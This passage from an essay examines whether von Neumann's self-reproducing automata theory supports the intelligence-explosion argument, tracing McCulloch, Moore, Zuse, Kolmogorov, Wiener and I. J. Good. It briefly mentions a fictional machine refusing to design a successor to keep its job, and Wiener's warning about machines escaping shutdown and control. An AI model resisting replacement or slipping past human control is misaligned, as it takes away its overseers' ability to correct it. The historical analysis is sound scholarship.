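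Some critics think premise 2 is false in the sense that matters. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, argued in *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012) that no machine can create a machine of a higher computational class. Computer scientists rank machines by the problems they can solve given unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are in the class of Turing machines. Hypothetical "hypercomputers" are in a higher class because they could solve problems that no Turing machine can, such as determining for every program whether it will ever stop.

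A simple argument supports Bringsjord's claim as it applies to ordinary computers. Suppose a program designed a hypercomputer made entirely of ordinary computing parts. An ordinary computer could simulate the program, read off the design, and then simulate the hypercomputer. That would let it solve the problem that Turing proved no ordinary computer can solve.

Bringsjord's argument depends on what parts are available. If a component existed in nature that did something uncomputable, a simple machine could install it by following instructions, just as von Neumann's constructor doesn't need the abilities of the things it builds. But nobody has found such a component, so it is reasonable to accept Bringsjord's point.

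Even if this is true, it does little harm to the case for runaway improvement, because that case doesn't require a higher computational class. With unlimited time and memory, a computer from the 1950s could run any program that a modern one can. All the progress since then has happened within one class, and so would any progress from today's AI to something far better than people at science and engineering. The theorem provers in the previous example are also all in the same class, yet each proves more than its parent.

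Bringsjord's argument would matter much more if human minds could do things that no Turing machine can, as he has long maintained. Machines could then never match people at everything, however long they kept improving. His claim about human minds is controversial, and von Neumann's theory has no bearing on it.

### The information limit

Description length sets a different limit. A closed lineage of machines that follows fixed rules can gain hardly any description length, and the gain can be bounded.

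Let K(X) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints a full description of X. Suppose that the founder, M₀, and its descendants follow fixed rules with no element of chance, that they live among a regular stock of parts, and that each machine has one heir. Here is a program that prints the description of the nth descendant, Mₙ. It consists of the shortest program for M₀, the shortest program for the number n, and an instruction to apply the rules until the nth heir appears and then print its description. The shortest program for Mₙ can't be longer than this one, so

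K(Mₙ) ≤ K(M₀) + K(n) + c.

The constant c covers the rules, the stock of parts and the final instruction. It is the same for every generation.

The middle term is tiny. The number one million takes 20 binary digits, plus about ten more to mark where the number ends. If the founder's shortest description is ten million bits long, the shortest description of its millionth descendant can be longer by at most about thirty bits plus the constant. In the theorem provers, for example, only the generation number and what follows from it change from one machine to the next.

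The limit applies to a single line of descent. Suppose instead that every machine has two children, one that adds a 0 to its description and one that adds a 1. After n generations the family includes every string of n digits, most of which have no short description. But to pick out one member, you have to say which child to follow at each step, which takes one bit per generation. If a fixed rule makes the choice, such as keeping the child that does better on a certain test, the rule and the test become part of the constant and the limit applies again.

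A single line can therefore grow faster than this in descriptive complexity only if it takes in information from outside or uses chance. The physicist Frank Tipler, quoted in *More Recent Developments*, gave an example of outside input around 1980. He argued that a self-reproducing space probe could never become obsolete, because its makers could radio it instructions for building the latest devices. Those improvements would come from the makers, but a machine that ran its own experiments would take in new information without anyone's help, so it could still count as running away.

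The limit still allows large gains in ability. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess ending with seven pieces or fewer, and the tables fill many terabytes. A short program containing the rules of chess can generate them all, so by the measure K they are hardly more complex than the rules. A founder that knew only the rules would have to search through the possible moves each time. A descendant with the finished tables would play the same endings perfectly and at once, making it much faster and more skilful than the founder with barely any change in K.

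K doesn't limit size either. Sipper reports Vitányi's result that, in grids of cells like von Neumann's, the number of active cells that can arise from a given starting number grows faster than any computable function of that number.

The limit does restrict what information about the world a closed line can contain. Redesign alone can't give a machine the layout of a city or the side effects of a new drug if those facts don't follow from what its founder contained. A closed line might make a lot of progress in mathematics and programming, where a great deal follows from a few rules, but it would soon need outside data in medicine.

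### From better machines to better designers

Premise 3 introduces intelligence into the argument. Von Neumann's machine reproduces equally well no matter what its extra device D does. Myhill's result is about proving theorems, and Laing's is about inheritance.

Zhang and colleagues use a three-level classification by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. At the lowest level, a system changes its own code without necessarily getting better, as some computer viruses do to avoid detection. At the middle level, a system gets better at its task, but its method of improvement stays the same. At the highest level, the method itself improves. The line of theorem provers is at the middle level, because its rule for making successors never changes. Runaway improvement needs the highest level, or at least a fixed method that can improve the machines a great deal.

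AI systems are software, and people already train them to write and test software. A system that gets better at this work is getting better at part of what its own designers do. This is a good reply to the objection that designing a better mind is a special skill that needn't improve along with other skills, since a machine can become superb at chess endings and remain useless at engineering. But the reply depends on facts about software and AI research, not on automata theory.

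Self-reference alone would not fill the gap, because a complete description of oneself is only data. Case writes that what his robot does with its self-knowledge is "whatever was built into it", and a robot with no skill at design could read its own program in the mirror without finding an improvement. Zhang and colleagues do make self-reference a requirement for full, autonomous self-improvement. Laing also thought it valuable for a system to be able to explore its own structure, partly because it could then generate and evaluate options for its own behaviour.

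Complete self-knowledge may also not be necessary. Human engineers have designed successive generations of AI without knowing how their own brains work, because they only had to understand the machine they were building. An AI could likewise design a successor that works on quite different principles without fully understanding itself. The requirement is more plausible for a system that modifies itself in place, the case Zhang and colleagues analyse.

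### Gains that shrink

Suppose that every generation really is a better designer than the last. That still doesn't amount to a runaway, as a little arithmetic shows. Imagine that one could measure design ability with a single number, and give the founder a score of 1. The second machine is 10% better than the founder, the third is 5% better than the second, the fourth is 2.5% better than the third, and the gain goes on halving. The scores are

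1 × 1.1 = 1.1
1.1 × 1.05 = 1.155
1.155 × 1.025 ≈ 1.184
1.184 × 1.0125 ≈ 1.199

and so on. Every machine is better than its parent, and the improvement never stops. But the score never gets past about 1.214. After a million generations, the line is still only about 21% better than its founder.

The outcome depends on how fast the gains shrink. If they stay at 10% each generation, the score doubles within eight generations. In an intermediate case, the first gain is 10% and later gains are a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on.

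| Gain in successive generations | Score after 10 | Score after 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.59 | about 13,800 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … | 1.33 | 1.67 | None |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 1.21 | 1.21 | About 1.214 |

In general, the score has an upper limit if and only if the percentages add up to a finite total, as in the last row, where they add up to 20%. But a score with no upper limit can still grow too slowly for a runaway. In the middle row, it takes about 620 generations to double and about six billion to reach ten.

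The time per generation matters as well. Suppose the gain stays at 10%, but each generation takes 10% longer than the last because the remaining problems are harder. If the first generation takes a year, then the score after t years of completed generations is 1 + t/10. The score grows only linearly, even though every generation brings the same percentage gain.

Critics of premise 4 usually argue that designers find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Its defenders usually argue that later designers are better and that there can be many more of them, since a machine that can make a thousand copies of itself can put a thousand designers on the harder problems. Whether this makes up for the extra difficulty depends on numbers that nobody can derive from a general theory of machines. Von Neumann gave no rate of improvement, and neither the theorem about ever better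 provers nor the idea of self-inspection implies one.

Zhang and colleagues report that AI systems that repeatedly revise their own work often level off after a few rounds. Much of the evidence they cite is from 2023 and 2024, and some of it concerns models correcting their own answers, which is very different from designing a successor.

### Time, materials and testing

Von Neumann assumed away most of the obstacles that premise 5 concerns, and nothing in his model depends on how long reproduction takes. Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer who wanted to build a self-reproducing workshop, paid more attention to these obstacles. *More Recent Developments* describes a 1967 article in which he introduced the term *Rahmen*, or frame, for everything a self-reproducing system's surroundings must provide, which might include raw materials, energy, tools, information and prefabricated parts. A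 system is less autonomous if it depends on a more elaborate frame.

An AI's frame includes chip factories, power stations and the people who run them. A line of AI systems that depends on all this could still improve a great deal on existing computers, if each generation found better ways of using them. The dependence is a stronger objection to runaway improvement if each generation needs, say, ten times as much computing power as the last, because the line would soon have to wait for new factories and power stations to be built.

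Testing can slow improvement even when materials are plentiful. Suppose a machine takes a month to design its successor, and each successor designs twice as fast as its parent. The design times are then one month, half a month, a quarter and so on, which add up to two months for infinitely many generations. If each new machine must also be tested for a month, however clever it is, only about ten generations fit into the first year, and after that the pace settles at one a month.

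Better machines might shorten the tests by replacing some experiments with simulations, or give up testing in favour of proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites part of its own code only when it has proved that the change is beneficial. According to Zhang and colleagues, builders of practical self-improving systems have abandoned such proofs and rely on measured performance.

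Measured performance is good evidence that one version is better than another at the things measured, but it can't establish that later versions will keep improving. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) makes the same point about copying. A finite run can confirm that a machine has produced a given number of copies, but only a proof can show that it will produce copies without end.

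For a runaway, however, premises 4 and 5 have to hold only until the machines have passed human control or understanding. The gains could shrink to nothing after that. A line of machines that stops at 1.21 times its founder's ability would be harmless if it were still well below human designers, but could be harmful if the founder was already their equal. So the argument also requires an estimate of where the machines start and how far they have to go. Von Neumann's critical size doesn't provide one, because it is unrelated to human ability.

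## Who first read the theory as a forecast of machines that improve?

Warren McCulloch, the neurophysiologist who had questioned von Neumann at the Hixon Symposium, seems to have been the first scientist to extend the theory to machines that build better machines. In his September 1952 talk, *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, he used it to explain where human beings came from rather than to predict the future. Over the next decade, several other scientists wrote about machines that reproduce and improve, but not all of them got the idea from von Neumann.

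The idea of machines that improve is much older than von Neumann's theory. Taylor and Dorin trace it to the 1860s in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. Around 1867, the future economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that learned from experience and built others like itself. The copies would vary slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would run longest, so the machines would evolve by natural selection. In 1935, thirteen years before the Hixon lecture, the science fiction writer John W. Campbell described a thinking machine whose makers set it the task of making better versions of itself. This is the core of premise 3, that offspring are better designers than their parents. A later writer who mentions improving machines may therefore not have drawn on von Neumann at all.

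### McCulloch's learning machine

McCulloch credited von Neumann with the paradox that a machine seems able to make only simpler machines, and with the discovery that this limit disappears once the machine is complex enough. He then listed the equipment: an assembling machine, a duplicator for the tape, and "a generalized Turing machine", meaning a general-purpose computer.

The first two are von Neumann's constructor and copier. McCulloch added the computer, which von Neumann's design doesn't need, and made it central to his argument. He said that because the machine is "inherently capable of learning", it could make other machines better adapted to its environment.

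Earlier in the talk, he had explained why such a machine can learn. The outside world can print marks on a Turing machine's tape, as the machine itself can, and the same marks can serve as data or instructions, so experience can change what the machine does next. His example was a machine that learns chess without being told the rules. Its opponent quits whenever the machine makes an illegal move, and the machine works out the rules from the games that continue. He cited an estimate that it would have to store about 10¹³ bits, a little over a terabyte, but thought the rest of its circuitry could be no more complicated than that of some computers of the time.

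McCulloch added the idea of learning himself. The computer scientist Heinz Muehlenbein reports that von Neumann doubted that learning from a teacher would lead to artificial intelligence, and concentrated instead on complication and self-reproduction. Von Neumann's suggestion about machines that learn from experience appears only in his unfinished manuscript.

McCulloch did not explain how a machine's learning would reach its offspring, which inherit only what is on the tape. A machine that stored its chess skill on the tape could pass it on. But to give its offspring sharper sensors or faster circuits, it would have to work out which changes to the description on the tape would produce them, and McCulloch gave no method for doing so.

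He strengthened premise 2, that offspring can exceed their parents, by offering a cause of improvement other than lucky accidents. But he did not supply premise 3, because a line of machines that keeps adjusting to its surroundings might never get better at designing anything.

He claimed only that such machines are possible, and he applied the idea to the past. Two colleagues had told him that the machine's specification would need about as much information as one full-sized protein molecule can carry. He believed this was the smallest molecule that could reproduce (biologists soon gave that role to DNA and RNA). He therefore suggested that man might have evolved through a long line of robots, each "begotten of simpler robots", going back to the primordial slime. He used the remark about better adapted machines to make a point about human ancestry, though it can look like an early version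 of the intelligence explosion when quoted alone.

### Moore's plants that must not evolve

The American mathematician Edward Moore proposed machines that would copy themselves but not improve. In *Scientific American* in 1956, he used von Neumann's machine as the starting point for what he called artificial living plants. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the plants would extract raw materials from air, water and soil, run on sunlight and build copies of themselves. They would start on seashores and perhaps spread to deserts, the ocean surface and Antarctica, and their owners would harvest useful materials from them.

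Moore thought the project might take five to ten years and cost $50–70 million if it went well. A machine's energy needs grow with its mass, but the sunlight it collects grows only with its surface area, so he expected the plants to be small or very thin. To be worth the investment, they would have to double in number faster than money does at compound interest.

He also advised against giving them any ability to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". This would be harder than it sounds, because a stray change to the description in von Neumann's design can be inherited. Preventing evolution therefore means catching copying errors as well as leaving out any device for improvement. Suppose that one copy in a million has a heritable error that the checks miss. After twenty doublings, one plant has become about a million, and at least one such error is more likely than not. Most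 errors would be harmful or make no difference. But if an error stopped a plant from making anything for its owners, the plant could put all its material into copies, and its descendants might eventually outnumber the rest.

Moore's article was a proposal with a brief warning. It applies premise 1, that machines can copy themselves, to physical machines, and it addresses the limits on energy and materials that premise 5 concerns. It treats premise 2 as a danger to avoid. The plants would multiply exponentially without becoming more capable.

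Even self-replication without improvement could alarm people. In 1958 the geneticist Lionel Penrose showed a film in Montreal of wooden blocks that link up into copies of a starting pair. The *Montreal Gazette* worried that such work might lead to an artificial replicator that got "out of control", although his simplest pairs always made exact copies of themselves.

### Zuse's factory seed

Konrad Zuse, the German computer pioneer, went further than McCulloch or Moore. He gave the talk *Gedanken zur Automation und zum Problem der technischen Keimzelle* ("Thoughts on Automation and the Problem of the Technical Germ-Cell") (Zuse 1957) on 28 May 1957 at the Technical University of Berlin, which was giving him an honorary doctorate. He asked what the simplest workshop was from which a complete industrial plant could grow. The workshop would need enough kinds of machine to make every machine in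 it.

According to *From Idea to Reality*, he imagined that such a workshop could build a slightly smaller copy of itself, which would build a smaller one still, down to a microscopic seed. Reversing the steps would turn the seed back into a full-sized plant, so engineers could sow factories and supply them with materials and energy. He admitted that different physical principles apply at different scales, and left that problem for later research. At the end he added that the seed could also produce computing devices, which might eventually make inventions and develop mathematics "better than man". He asked his audience to forgive him for letting his imagination run further than usual.

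Zuse probably did not get the idea of the workshop from von Neumann. His handwritten notebooks show that he was already thinking about similar ideas in 1941, seven years before the Hixon lecture. In his own lecture, Zuse also did not discuss the information and control that would drive the process, which von Neumann had worked out. Someone building on von Neumann would probably have mentioned the tape, even in a short speech.

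The source of the remark about inventive computers is less clear. *From Idea to Reality* cites the notebooks as evidence for the factory seed, not for that remark. Popular magazines had covered von Neumann's work by 1957, and the summary printed with Zuse's lecture describes self-rebuilding workshops as a problem already discussed elsewhere, though it names no one. So Zuse may have known of the theory by then, but there is no sign that he used it.

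Zuse's remark was a hopeful speculation about the distant future. It comes closer to premise 3 than anything in McCulloch or Moore, because a machine that is better than people at inventing could presumably invent better machines, as Good argued in 1965. But Zuse gave no reason why reproduction would lead to such a machine. A factory that can grow computers still needs somebody to design them. Better computers were also a minor part of his plan. *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems*, a page from the Zuse archive, presents the scheme as an advanced manufacturing concept, a universal factory that turns raw materials and energy into various products.

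### Kolmogorov's yes in principle

On 6 April 1961, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave a lecture called "Automata and Life" at Moscow State University. He asked whether machines can reproduce and, if so, whether progressive evolution could lead to machines of "a higher degree of perfection" than the originals, in the translation that *From Idea to Reality* quotes.

He answered that nothing rules it out. Kolmogorov (1961) set out the main argument in *Письмо А. И. Бергу* ("Letter to A. I. Berg"), addressed to Aksel Berg, the engineer who headed the Soviet Academy's council on cybernetics. He proposed to define life and thought purely by what a system does, so that anything with which one can sensibly discuss modern science or literature would count as thinking. Because this definition doesn't mention what the system is made of, one has to accept that people could in principle create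 living and thinking beings. A popular account of the lecture, in the collection *Cybernetics Expected and Cybernetics Unexpected* (edited by Berg, Kol'man and Pekelis, 1968), adds that a human being is a material system of finite complexity, which automata could therefore simulate.

Since organisms reproduce and evolve, the same reasoning suggests that machines could do so too. This supports premises 1 and 2 without relying on von Neumann, whom the popular account doesn't mention. It is weaker support than a design, because it removes an objection without showing how to build anything. It also doesn't show how fast machines would improve, since evolution took billions of years to get from the first organisms to people.

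Kolmogorov referred to selection, which is missing from von Neumann's printed lecture of 1949. He wrote of systems that develop by "eliminating unsuitable copies and reproducing the improved ones". But he did not think that improvement always depends on reproduction. *Письмо А. И. Бергу* prints, alongside the letter, an outline found among his papers that puts improvement and reproduction under separate headings. Under improvement, it lists variation and selection, but also learning by trial and self-programming, both of which a single machine can do without ever copying itself.

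He also gave a reason to doubt that machines could improve by trying every possible design. If three switches control a lamp, they have eight combined settings, and the lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for the lamp. With five switches there are 32 settings and 2³² rules, more than four billion. Faster machines can search further, but the number of possibilities grows so quickly that Kolmogorov expected some searches to remain impossible at any level of technology. He was discussing thought in general, but the point bears on premise 4, that the gains from one generation to the next do not shrink too fast. To keep improving, a line of machines would need a way to find promising designs without checking them all.

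Kolmogorov claimed only that this was possible, and he cautioned that real progress was still much more modest than popular articles suggested. He didn't mean it as a warning, since he called the fear that automata might imitate people silly. The philosopher E. Kol'man replied in the 1968 collection, which he co-edited, that even machines that reproduced and improved themselves would do so only because their designers had given them the ability. That may be true of the first machine, but it doesn't limit how far its descendants could go. A program had already learned to beat its own programmer at checkers, which was a small counterexample to any such limit.

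### Wiener's two kinds of learning

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed that program, by Arthur Samuel of IBM, in "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines", a chapter he added to his 1948 book *Cybernetics* for its second edition in 1961. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Wiener treated learning and reproduction as two ways for living things to adapt. An animal that learns adapts within its lifetime, while a species adapts over generations because its members reproduce with heritable variations, some of which prove useful. He added that much of human evolution had gone into making people good at learning. On that account, one process of improvement had improved another, which comes close to recursive self-improvement. But he was writing about mammals and did not suggest that a line of machines might improve in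 this way.

When he turned to machines, he discussed learning and reproduction separately. A game-playing program of the kind he described chooses moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. Every few games, it calculates from its record which weights would have won most often and switches to those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Samuel's program could beat Samuel himself.

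Wiener's warning was about machines of this kind. People had often told him that learning machines posed no new danger because we could always turn them off. He replied that we could do so in time only if we knew the danger point had come, and that we might not know this even if we had built the machine. The machine might also work too fast for us to notice. His main fear was that someone would program a machine to win a nuclear war without thinking hard enough about what winning meant. None of this requires machines that copy themselves or design successors, so Wiener's account of how we could lose control doesn't depend on most of the runaway argument.

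On reproduction, he credited von Neumann with showing that a machine can be complicated enough to reproduce itself. He then offered his own practical method, which copies the behaviour of an electronic circuit. One feeds the same random noise into the unknown circuit and into a set of standard circuits. The standard circuits are chosen so that the average product of any two of their outputs, G₁, G₂ and so on, is zero, and the average square of each is one. If the unknown circuit's output is

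F = c₁G₁ + c₂G₂ + …

then the average of F × G₁ is c₁, the average of F × G₂ is c₂, and so on. The apparatus measures these averages and sets its own dials to match. It then behaves like the unknown circuit, even if its insides are completely different.

*From Idea to Reality* objects that the original circuit plays no active part in its own reproduction, because the extra apparatus does all the copying. The method also doesn't help with improvement, because its goal is a perfect match and the best possible copy is only as good as the original.

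In the same year, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask asked what would keep evolving machines improving, a question von Neumann had left open. Pask argued that if many machines evolve together, each one's environment depends more and more on the others. Every advance by one machine can then create a new problem for the rest, and the designer doesn't have to build in a drive to improve. This is a reason to expect the gains to continue, as premise 4 requires. But the machines would be getting better at dealing with one another, which need not make them better designers.

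## Did Good's intelligence explosion rest on von Neumann's theory?

Nothing in I. J. Good's two main texts on the idea suggests that it rested on von Neumann's theory. Good described the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958 and called it an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper. He cited von Neumann once in the lecture, on another subject, and not at all in the paper. He did not mention self-reproducing machines in either.

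Good may well have known von Neumann's theory. He had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War and read widely about computers and brains, and von Neumann's Hixon lecture had been in print since 1951. Good's failure to cite the theory doesn't prove that it didn't influence him, but one can still check whether his argument needs any of von Neumann's results.

### One citation, about unreliable parts

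Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is mostly about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to classify shapes without precise instructions. By "automata" Good meant artificial brains of this kind.

Good cites von Neumann for work on getting reliable results from unreliable components, which might help someone design a brain but has nothing to do with machines that build machines. The citation appears where Good asks how much a single neuron matters. Large assemblies of neurons might do the brain's work, or each neuron might be as essential as a component in a computer, so that cutting one would often change behaviour. Good mentions the theories von Neumann worked on as falling between these two views. Von Neumann's remedy for unreliable components was redundancy. If three components do the same job,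 each fails independently one time in a hundred, and a majority vote decides, the result is wrong only about three times in 10,000, provided the part that counts the votes never fails.

Good also cited Edward Moore, who had proposed the artificial living plants, but only for a paper on reliability that Moore wrote with Claude Shannon. Good's three citations of McCulloch don't include the 1952 talk in which McCulloch relayed von Neumann's paradox about machines making machines.

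Good came closest to discussing reproduction in a conjecture about how brains grow. The human cortex has roughly 2³² neurons, and each neuron has about 32 dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. Good suggested that the cortex might grow from a single cell through 32 rounds of division, with each daughter cell having about one more dendrite than its parent. The offspring would then be slightly more complex than the parents, as in von Neumann's conjecture. But Good was trying to explain the wiring of the cortex and did not extend the idea to machines.

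At the end of the lecture, Good argued that once a good enough machine existed, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could start designing a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He said the outcome might be utopia or human extermination, so the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. He did not discuss how the better machine would be built, which is the question von Neumann's theory is about.

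An earlier passage of the lecture is more relevant to recursive self-improvement. Good said that an organisation learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. He called its method of improving the procedure a "procedure of type II". Improving that method is type II learning, and there can be higher types. Samuel's checkers program learned in the basic sense when it adjusted the weights it used to choose moves. It would have shown type II learning if it had also found better ways to adjust them. Good thought that successive layers of the cortex might correspond to higher types of learning, but he did not connect the idea to the intelligence explosion.

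### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
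4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good supported this passage with three references, all to his own work. His reference list has more than a hundred entries, none by von Neumann. He also found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. He would probably not have written that if he had thought von Neumann had already proved something similar.

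Good's argument doesn't involve copying. He considered a case with no successor machine, taken from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This would be runaway improvement in a single machine that never reproduces, so premise 1, that machines can copy themselves, would be irrelevant to it.

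Premises 2 and 3, that offspring exceed their parents and are better designers, come almost entirely from Good's definition. The definition doesn't fully supply them because the phrase "even better machines" is ambiguous. If a machine is a better designer than any person, it can design better machines than any person can, but the explosion requires it to design machines better than itself.

One can partly close this gap. Suppose people have a design ability of 1, and let f(d) be the ability of the best machine that a designer of ability d can produce. If the best machine people can build has ability 2, then f(1) = 2. A better designer can do whatever a worse one can, so f(2) is at least 2. If extra ability always helps a little, f(2) is more than 2, and each machine can design a better one.

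But that isn't enough for an explosion. If f(d) = 2√d, the machines have abilities of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, and never reach 4. If f(d) = 2d, they have abilities of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without limit. Both formulas give the same first machine, so no one could tell which was right from building it, or from Good's definition. Good needed premise 4, that the gains do not shrink too fast, and he assumed it when he wrote "unquestionably".

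The philosopher David Chalmers later made this assumption explicit. According to Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Chalmers's version of the argument assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the next AI. Yampolskiy also describes a program that speeds up other programs. Run on its own code, it might become 20% faster on the first pass and 3% faster on the second, and soon stop improving. This is only weak evidence against Good, because the program keeps applying one method, while Good's machine could look for a completely different design.

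Good's other conclusion, that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because the first ultraintelligent machine would by definition already have done so.

### One machine against a whole profession

Good's definition compares the machine with "any man", but no one person would design an ultraintelligent machine. He expected its design to begin only after many people had "talked big" and others had "built small". A machine that designs better than any single engineer might still design worse than the thousands who worked together to produce it.

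"Far surpass" leaves some room for this. A better answer is to have many machines, so copying would help Good's argument. In 1959 he expected a very short interval between having no very good machine and having "a great many exceedingly good ones". But an ordinary factory could make them, and if the machine is a program, people can copy the file. The machines don't have to reproduce themselves, so this answer doesn't depend on von Neumann's theory either.

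Premise 5 is that time, materials and testing do not stop the process. Good discussed the cost of the first machine at length, but he gave no costs or building times for its successors. He wrote that simulating every neuron in a human brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per neuron, and he doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million.

Good also expected the first machine to need an education much like a child's, with rewards and punishments. If every new design had to go through the same schooling, that could determine how quickly the machines improved. He probably wouldn't have worried much, since he thought the machine would soon be teaching its instructor rapidly, and it could presumably teach its successors too.

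### Did he borrow the threshold?

Good's wording coincides with von Neumann's in one phrase. In 1959 Good thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size", a phrase von Neumann had used in Illinois ten years earlier, in the passage about explosive growth.

Good could not have read the phrase "critical size" in von Neumann's Illinois lectures, which Burks published only in 1966. The Hixon text was available, but it uses "minimum level" instead. Good might have heard the phrase from someone, but he used it differently. Von Neumann's critical size concerns what automata can build, whereas Good's separates useful artificial brains from those that are not much use. Good gave no figure, but he had just discussed the number of neurons in the human cortex, about five billion, so he was probably thinking of something on that scale.

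Good reasoned that if machines were useless below his threshold, people would have hardly any time to adjust once machines crossed it. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition. His guess about usefulness was too pessimistic, since AI systems became widely useful while they were still much worse than people at many things.

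Nuclear physics is a more likely source for both "critical size" and "explosion". In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. In a mind below the critical size, an idea soon dies away, while in a larger one it sets off many more. Turing asked whether a machine could be made to work like a pile above the critical size. Good used the same imagery in 1965, when he described the brain's problem of keeping its own activity in check as the control of the "cerebral atomic reactor".

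Turing's thinking was closer to Good's than von Neumann's was, and Good and Turing had worked together. This doesn't prove that Good got the idea from Turing, since by the 1950s anyone could have thought of chain reactions. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, lists Good's lecture just after a 1951 prediction by Turing that thinking machines would before long outstrip people and eventually take control. Good added a specific mechanism, in which machines design better machines.

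Good had also suggested his own threshold before the lecture, in a review of *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. Good (1951) wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior if it could do its own programming. This threshold is an ability rather than a number of parts, and von Neumann's constructor lacks that ability because it writes none of its own instructions.

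### Cost, components and "regeneration"

Good's remarks on cost in 1965 also suggest a threshold. The computer engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that people who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. This was a guess, made without any calculation, about how quickly ability rises with spending near the human level. Von Neumann's theory could not have supplied it, because the theory has no measure of intelligence.

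Elsewhere in the paper, Good argued against any fixed number of components. He suggested that a well-designed machine with 10⁹ components might be able to learn its way to ultraintelligence, while a much more carelessly designed one might need 10¹³, or 10,000 times as many. Unlike von Neumann's number, Good's depends on the designer's skill even when the parts are the same.

The word "regeneration" in Good's paper could mislead someone looking for traces of the automata work. It sounds like self-reproduction, but Good took it from communications engineering, where it means restoring a signal, not building a new machine. When a telegraph pulse arrives blurred by noise, the receiver replaces it with the clean pulse that was probably sent. Good thought the brain does something similar when we hear a sentence and remember its meaning but not its exact sound, which leaves less to store.

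Good used "mutation" to mean a step change in the strength of a connection between artificial neurons. He proposed that a connection should sometimes become a step stronger after successful use, and sometimes a step weaker when idle. These mutations are part of how one machine learns within its lifetime and, unlike von Neumann's, have nothing to do with offspring.

### The two explosions compared

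| | Von Neumann, 1949 | Good, 1959 and 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | Complication, which he did not define | Intelligence, including skill at design |
| What a machine does for its successor | Builds it | Designs it |
| Starting point | A critical size, perhaps millions of parts | A machine better at design than any person |
| Source of better designs | Left open; mutation is one possibility | The machine's own work |
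| Role of self-reproduction | The example that shows decline is not inevitable | None |
| Main gap | No reason for the increases to continue | No reason for the gains to stay large |

The two arguments are almost complementary. Von Neumann described a machine that can build things but must be given the plans, while Good described one that can design things but needs somebody to build them. A machine that did both would depend less on people. But Good did not propose one, and his intelligence explosion could happen with people running the factories.

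Von Neumann's universal constructor could help Good answer a critic who insists that no machine can build a machine more complicated than itself. But the critic could reply that no machine can design one, and von Neumann didn't answer that objection. Yampolskiy treats a version of it as the fundamental open problem in the field, asking whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable "and so a more complex" system. That inference from capability to complexity is doubtful, because a successor can be far more capable with hardly any increase in description length, as with the chess-ending tables.

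Good did not use automata theory when he summarised his case a few years later. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he referred to a "previously published argument" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

### Minsky's "rapid evolutionary process"

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made a similar prediction in *Scientific American* in 1966. Once people have written programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". He expected the machine to improve itself and its model of itself, and to start showing what we call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. He could not say how soon this would happen, but thought the world would not be the same afterward.

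Yampolskiy quotes this passage beside Good's definition and von Neumann's sentence about explosive growth, and says that all three men published in 1966. That makes the ideas look closer in time than they were, since Good's paper came out in 1965 and von Neumann gave his lecture in 1949.

Minsky had a closer personal connection to von Neumann than Good did, having known him at Princeton in the early 1950s. But he doesn't mention von Neumann in the quoted passage, and the process he describes is not much like the one in the Illinois lecture. He probably used "evolutionary" to mean only that the changes would build on one another, since he wrote about a machine that improves itself rather than a population whose members reproduce, vary and compete.

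The machine's "model of itself" resembles the description on von Neumann's tape. But von Neumann's automaton only follows and copies its description, whereas Minsky presumably wanted the machine to study its model to find out what was wrong with itself. Minsky had a nearer source in his own 1965 paper, "Matter, Mind and Models", which had already used people's models of themselves to explain what they believe about their own minds.

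Good started with a machine, built by people, that already surpasses everyone. Minsky required only a program that can really improve itself. Such a program might start well below human ability, and it would then have to keep improving on its own until it reached the level Good assumed. Yampolskiy mentions critics who doubt that this is possible, because they think a machine would need more than human ability to start the process. Good avoids that objection by assuming such a machine from the outset, but his argument doesn't cover how people would build one.

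## What did Drexler take from von Neumann?

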